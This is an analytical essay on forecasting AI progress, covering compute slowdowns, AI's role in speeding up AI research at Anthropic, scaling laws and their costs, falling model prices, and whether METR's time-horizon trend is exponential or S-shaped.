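Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how much a compute slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Researchers improve *A* by running experiments, which take compute *E* of their own:

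$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent *β* reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *λ* how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at *λ/β* times that rate. Compute therefore helps twice, once in training and once by improving the methods. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the growth rates *g* are related by

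$$g_{\text{horizon}} = s\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

where *s* is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so *s* must have been roughly constant as well. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

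They then applied this to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its compute spending, which stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models have more improvement left to make, so more of it happens after the slowdown.

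A test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families gave the model some support. Within each family, the horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, though it levelled off a little at the top. If that levelling off is real, *s* is falling and the delays would be longer. Whitfill and colleagues suggest it may instead have appeared because Meta trained its Llama models on the same text whatever their size, so the ratio of text to model size varied. The fit improved when they adjusted for this, but they don't consider the evidence decisive.

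A bigger doubt is whether compute caused the trend. Companies also hired more researchers during those years, so we can't tell from two steady lines on a chart how much each input contributed. The forecast also rules out the second loop by assuming that experimental compute limits research and that extra labour, human or artificial, wouldn't speed it up.

### AI systems in AI research

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

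Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the same Anthropic chart has no cases in which AI completed a research task entirely by itself. He also looks at OpenAI's internal data, in which the company's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A research project contains many such tasks, so people still have to step in often.

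Even when AI writes most of the code, research may speed up only a little. Suppose a research team spends 30% of its time coding, and AI does 80% of that coding instantly. The team saves 24% of its time and works about 1.3 times as fast. If AI did all the coding, the team would still work only about 1.4 times as fast, because it would spend as long as before choosing experiments, waiting for them and discussing the results.

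The second loop depends on how much faster the models improve, and Anthropic's estimates of this rose during 2026. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7.

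The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

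The estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is higher than the Haiku card's figure because METR included models that Anthropic hasn't released. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

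The factor of two calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. It is also easy to detect an acceleration that isn't there. When Ho and colleagues ran their own, simpler detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, the method found one 38% of the time on average. METR's case is stronger than one based only on a change in trend, because its staff also saw internal data and talked to researchers.

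METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that the pace doubled and would have risen by only 20% without AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes would help others go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that AI is speeding up the research but "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

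Anthropic's staff reported far higher numbers in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### Whether the second loop can sustain itself

Research can speed up without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two by asking what would happen if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The total elasticity of new algorithmic improvements (*Ȧ*) with respect to existing algorithmic efficiency (*A*) is

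$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The second term is the feedback loop through the models, in which better algorithms raise capability *C* and more capable models find further improvements.

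If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology improves, and if it is above 1, growth speeds up by itself. Growth stays exponential only if the total is exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence. Companies kept the steady trend of recent years going with 3.3 times as many chips each year and, at the leading laboratories, two to three times as many staff, so the trend is no sign of a self-sustaining loop.

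Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups AI engineers report, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Naam is much more doubtful, and calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

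Their disagreement makes a large difference even below the threshold. On a simplified reading of the model, a return of 9% when 15% is necessary means that a first gain of 1 leads to a second of about 0.6, a third of 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. The loop would then make algorithms improve up to two and a half times as fast as they would without it, as long as companies kept adding people and chips. Naam's estimate gives a total of between 1.1 and 1.25. METR's doubling, if most of it is due to AI, fits the higher estimate better. But it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout.

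The 9% estimate may also be too high because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. METR's experience with the polls at Anthropic suggests that such reports can be several times the true figure.

A loop that passes the threshold can later fall back below it. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that stage to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which models become very good at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, while their usefulness in the rest of the economy grows at the old pace. Then the second loop would speed up without bringing in much extra revenue for the first.

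Patel thinks the spurt may be large. He compares AI research to mathematics because both reward enormous persistence in trying out ideas. In mathematics, models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him and contrasts his view with that of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the one before.

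A computer can often check a mathematical proof with little compute, but testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI researchers need as many experiments as human researchers do, a company with a million of them would mostly have more experiments waiting for chips. They might instead learn more from each experiment, but there is little public data on this. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would block further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. But its staff changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and have no confidence in that conclusion.

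## What each tenfold increase in compute buys

Training a language model with ten times as much compute improves it by a small amount, which researchers can predict fairly well beforehand. Optimists and sceptics mostly agree on this but disagree about whether the improvement is worth the money.

### The scaling law

In the first stage of training, a language model gives a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 6 means the model typically gave the right fragment a chance of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

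No model can reach zero, because people don't write predictably enough. The part of the loss above this floor is the reducible error, and it falls as a power of the training compute *C*:

$$L(C) - L_\infty = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L*∞ is the floor, *a* depends on the training methods, and *α* sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI estimated *α* at 0.05. They left out the floor, so in their formula the whole loss is reducible. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

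The line held over such a wide range that a company could estimate how good a much bigger model would be before paying for it. Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on more text, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. The paper's formula includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and its estimates imply an *α* of about 0.15 for the error above that floor. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of this error, which makes up a shrinking share of the total loss as models approach the floor.

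### Ord's case against scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that these laws show scaling to be "poor but predictable". He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On Kaplan's figures, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of text with the 11th and the number of parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists seldom see powers above 3 in problems they consider practical to solve.

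Ord's measure makes the gains look especially small. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy as he defines it only doubles, but the probability the model typically assigns to the right fragment rises twentyfold. Neither measure shows how much more useful the model has become to a customer.

Ord's other example is the GPT series. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. Each model was clearly better than the last, but Ord points out that people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources in any other activity. He doesn't deny that AI has progressed quickly, but he objects that developers have used exponentially growing inputs to get steady gains, and that growth can't continue forever.

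Ord argues that better methods don't change this because they only reduce the constant in front of the formula. Even if researchers make training three times as efficient each year, each improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last. This claim is probably too strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, in which all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Methods that help large models more than small ones make the curve steeper, though developers still need the compute to build large models.

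### Why charts with a logarithmic cost axis mislead

The table applies Kaplan's formula to six successive tenfold increases in compute. The last column gives the extra compute, in multiples of the starting amount, needed to reduce the loss by 1% of its original value.

| Compute | Loss remaining | Extra compute per point removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 | 89% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 79% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 104 |
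| 10,000 | 63% | 1,170 |
| 100,000 | 56% | 13,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 147,000 |

On a logarithmic axis, the rows are evenly spaced and the loss falls gently and steadily. On an ordinary axis a metre wide, the first five rows would all sit within the first centimetre, and the curve would be almost flat after that. Researchers need the logarithmic axis to fit the data on one page, but readers may assume that distance along it is proportional to compute.

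Ord's first example is Kaplan's charts, which have logarithmic scales on both axes and are cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner. The apparent steepness of the lines is therefore meaningless. His second example is from 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The points rose in a nearly straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by about the same factor. Ord writes that in computer science, a method that needs exponentially more compute for linear gains is usually close to brute force.

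### Training, reinforcement learning and thinking time

A company can spread the cost of training over all its users. If a training run costs $500 million and the model answers ten billion requests, training adds five cents to the cost of each. It can't spread the cost of inference compute, which the model uses to answer each request. If a better answer takes ten times as much inference compute, it costs about ten times as much to produce, however many customers the company has.

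Reinforcement learning is part of training, but it often makes the model more expensive to run. In the first stage of training, a model gets feedback on every fragment of text. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of fragments and receive a single score at the end, so it learns much less from the same amount of compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains how Ord tried to measure the difference from OpenAI's o1 charts. In those charts, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He also argued that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching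 models to make good use of longer answers, which customers have to pay for to get the benefit.

Epoch AI agrees with much of this but doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the slopes depend on a handful of points. In another, much smaller experiment, a better method of reinforcement learning more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently in its first reasoning models, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the training cost. As that part grows, developers have more reason to use compute efficiently, but each further multiplication of reinforcement learning also adds more to the total cost. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later.

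### What an hour of replaced work costs

METR's time horizon doesn't include cost. METR gives a model more compute until its success rate stops rising, which METR (2026) compares to reporting the score at the highest reasonable level of spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked how much a model costs per hour of human work at its time horizon. If running a model costs $20 for a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

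Ord used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each model's horizon grows with spending. For people the line is almost straight, at about $120 an hour, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise quickly at first and then flatten. He looked for each curve's "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

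At their lowest hourly rates, the models were all cheaper than people, ranging from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. But near the limit of its abilities, a model could cost 10 to 100 times its lowest rate. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. On tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it succeeds half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt. Each success therefore cost about $1,050, while a person would charge $180.

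Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical uses will fall further and further behind METR's trend. The evidence is weak for such a strong conclusion. Ord had few models, calculated no correlation coefficients and didn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates based on o1, and Ord suspects they were several times too high.

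A rising cost per task doesn't show inefficiency if the tasks are also getting longer. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that the cost of an AI system should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same work. A model that costs $5 for a one-hour task and $10 for a two-hour task is equally good value on both. Ord's hourly measure already accounts for task length, so this objection doesn't explain the rise he found. It does apply to anyone who cites rising cost or token use per task as proof of waste. Even an agent whose hourly cost stays constant on well-specified tasks may waste a lot of compute on messier work, where it has to find out what the customer wants.

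### Altman's reading of the same curve

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts the curve that worries Ord. In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If we count each tenfold increase in resources as one unit of intelligence, each further unit takes ten times the resources of the last.

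Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If compute alone caused the rise, a tenfold increase would add about 20 points. If better methods also made training six times as efficient each year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute would add only 9 or 10.

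Altman thinks the price is worth paying because the social and economic value of each extra unit is "super-exponential", meaning that each unit multiplies the value by a larger factor than the one before. For example, the first extra unit might triple the value, the second multiply it by 9, the third by 27 and the fourth by 81.

| Extra units of intelligence | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
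|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 59,049 | 5.9 |

An investor would have a poor return after the second step but a very good one by continuing. If each unit only tripled the value, the return would get worse at every step. The return therefore depends on how quickly value grows, and Altman offers no measurements of that. Ord writes in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns could grow faster than costs, and that a system able to do more than half of all human work might justify an enormous bill. He treats this as a possibility, while Altman gives it as a reason to expect exponentially growing investment to continue.

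A small drop in error may be worth a lot. On Kaplan's exponent, 70 times the compute cuts the loss by only 19%, but users could see the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in a few sentences. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is 2%, the job succeeds 13% of the time. At 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.5%, 61%. The first halving almost triples the success rate, the second raises it by about two-thirds, and later halvings add less and less. The value of doing any one job therefore levels off. For value to keep accelerating, better models must keep making new and more valuable jobs possible.

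Company accounts give Altman some support. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the reported revenue run rate of $65 billion is right, sales have more than kept up with that bill. But revenue also grows when more people use a model of the same quality, so the figures don't show what an extra unit of intelligence is worth.

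### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Ord compared models that were among the best available when they came out. A customer who waits can often buy the same ability from a cheaper model, and Epoch AI argues that this makes the cost burden temporary. Developers can cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one's answers (distillation) or by teaching models to reason more briefly. Newer chips also do more calculation per dollar. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total was still only about a third of o4-mini's cost.

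*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) made a broader estimate of how fast the cost of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was 4.7-fold a year, but it used so few models that the data are consistent with no fall at all. After removing the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, the paper attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

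In the same data, the cost of running the best model grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, so some of the progress in scores came from higher spending. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, progress at constant cost was about half as fast on the science questions, but only 15% to 20% slower on mathematics and software repairs.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall in price. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. The main estimate is that it fell by about 40% a year, entirely because better models entered the market at similar prices. It did not fall measurably in the first seven months of 2026.

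The price per completed task matters more to customers than the price per token, which can mislead if newer models use more tokens. Zhu's data don't show whether the price per task has fallen or risen. The data rely on a single measurement of each model's token use, taken in July or August 2026 and applied to all earlier months. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman (2026) used to estimate that the cost of completing tasks falls thirteenfold each year. Zhu concludes that the data can't test that estimate.

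| Source | What stays constant | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Three Observations* | "a given level of AI" | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | 27% on FrontierMath | about 5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | tasks completed | 13-fold |
| Zhu, per token | capability score | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, per task | capability score | none established |

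The large figures mostly track the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers everything on sale, popular or not. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only about 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. The large figures may also be too high for everyday work. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

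How long customers have to wait depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If prices fall fivefold a year, o3's $350 an hour drops to the human rate of $120 in eight months. It reaches $12, which might be low enough to make up for failures and checking, in about two years. At Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year, the same drops take about two years and more than six years. Ord's gap can also keep widening while prices fall. If each year's best models start out twice as expensive per hour as the previous year's, and prices then fall fivefold a year, the wait grows by about five months every year.

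### An earlier forecast of diminishing returns

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) and *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues made a case much like Ord's. They found that halving the error rate in image recognition had taken more than 500 times as much compute. They estimated that, on that trend, training a system to reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would cost about $100 billion. They warned that progress along the same lines was becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable.

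The warning that improvement would stay very expensive was right, but companies have been willing to pay far more than it implied. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Most of that money went into language models because investors expected them to be much more valuable, even though halving their loss takes far more compute than halving the error in image recognition. A single $100 billion training run would still cost more than twice what Anthropic now spends on all its compute in a year.

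Thompson and his colleagues had also said that further progress would require much more efficient methods. *The Price of Progress*, which Thompson co-wrote, estimates a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. This suggests that researchers have been finding such methods.

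## Whether the measured curve is exponential

The same AI models can appear to level off, improve steadily or improve exponentially, depending on how researchers score them. Before extrapolating a curve, a forecaster needs to know how much of its shape comes from the scoring method rather than the models.

### Three shapes from the same models

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score can rise by at most another 2.4 percentage points, so a chart of it will be almost flat from now on, however much the next models improve.

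Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks more like a straight line than an exponential. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, o1 (December 2024) at 142.3 and Astra (September 2026) at 167. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months or so and by 24.7 in about the same time after that. Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024 and puts the rise since then at 14 or 15 points a year.

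The time horizon METR measures has grown exponentially, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

All three shapes can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose a model's ability rises by one point a year, and each extra point lets it handle tasks four times as long. Its chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty, and every problem on one benchmark has a difficulty of 3.

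| Year | Ability | Score on the benchmark | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | 4 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 17 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 68 hours |

The Epoch index is an estimate of the second column. A percentage score compresses that column into a range from 0 to 100%, while each equal step in the column multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Real models roughly follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled almost six times, or about once every four points. A straight line on the index and an exponential curve on METR's chart are therefore largely the same finding, and a forecaster shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

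In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing scale can settle whether AI is improving exponentially. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. If the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, for example, any success would transform the world, and raising the success rate further would matter much less. Lewis concludes that scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

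He is right about ability in general. But the time horizon is measured in units of time, which mean something outside AI, so the claim that it doubles every four months can be true or false even if nobody can say what it would mean for ability to double. The unit also makes extrapolation possible. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of models in 2035, because nobody has yet written a benchmark hard enough to challenge them.

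Even minutes are an uneven scale for ability, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The best models crossed that range between late 2023 and early 2025, roughly when METR's trend seemed to speed up. The uneven scale may therefore explain some of the speed-up, but it can't explain all of it. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, and the horizon still grew from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, a doubling time of less than four months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

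### What METR has measured

METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and retested 14 models on it. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which predates the March correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
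| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about a factor of 2 or more each way |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (announced) | at least 16 h | no precise estimate |

The doubling time depends on the starting date and, to a lesser extent, on the tasks.

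| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old scores before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new suite, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. The scores of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

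The faster rates have predicted 2026 better than the long-run rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls making forecasts when Opus 4.5 was the leading model. The 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and two months later Mythos Preview was at the edge of what METR could measure.

### Why the newest values are the least certain

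A model's horizon is the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. Plenty of tasks fall on both sides of a weak model's horizon, but nearly all are shorter than a strong model's, so the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

The March 2026 correction is an example. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall more gradually than it did. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks, so the correction lowered their horizons most.

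METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. A few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them the curve dropped more steeply.

Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well, though METR found no sign that it had memorised them. The human times are noisy too, and METR has probably overestimated the length of the longest tasks most. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of that figure.

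These changes affect the trend much less than they affect the result for a single model. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 40% cut to Opus 4.6's horizon equals only about three months of progress.

The tasks provide too little data to estimate time horizons above 16 hours, even roughly. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and none is longer than 30 hours. In timed conditions, people have completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the others are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the suite as "nearly saturated", so the time horizon now has the same problem as the percentage scores it was meant to improve on.

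*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on the Epoch index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Ordinary growth, at one doubling every four months, would have raised it to 17. METR's result of at least 16 hours is compatible with both, so we can't tell from it whether the trend continued or broke sharply upwards.

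In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage of long tasks. According to Newsroom America, relying on a report in MIT Technology Review, they found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

### The case for a real exponential

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, defended extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared people who dismiss AI because it still makes mistakes to those who dismissed covid-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were low but doubling regularly. By extending METR's trend, he predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6's horizon passed eight hours in February, though a horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. His comparison is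 also weakened because epidemics follow S-curves, slowing down when the virus runs out of people to infect.

In METR's note on the limits of its measure, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, and by the extrapolation that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. But he says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

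The slope can be reliable even if every point on the chart is uncertain, because the points cover such a wide range. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon in 2019 may have been half a second or three seconds. Opus 4.6 came out seven years later with a horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 12 hours takes 16.4 doublings from half a second, or one every 5.1 months, and 13.8 doublings from three seconds, or one every 6.1 months. A sixfold uncertainty about the starting point therefore changes the doubling time by only a month.

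This argument works for the average rate over seven years but not for the last year or two, when the horizon has changed much less and errors matter more. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

Other kinds of task give the trend some independent support. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a similar method to existing benchmarks in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends. The horizons themselves differed greatly, and those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The data for many of these benchmarks are less reliable than METR's own.

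OpenAI's records of its own research offer another rough check. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. Two bands are very little data, and the March horizon lies outside both. Still, the growth rate is close to METR's, though the level is far lower. Naam uses an 80% success threshold instead and finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

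### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data to argue that progress may already be slowing. They took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They then fitted an S-curve directly to the horizons:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

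Here *d* is a model's release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and the two *δ*s set the steepness and timing. METR had written in its paper that an S-curve would have its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

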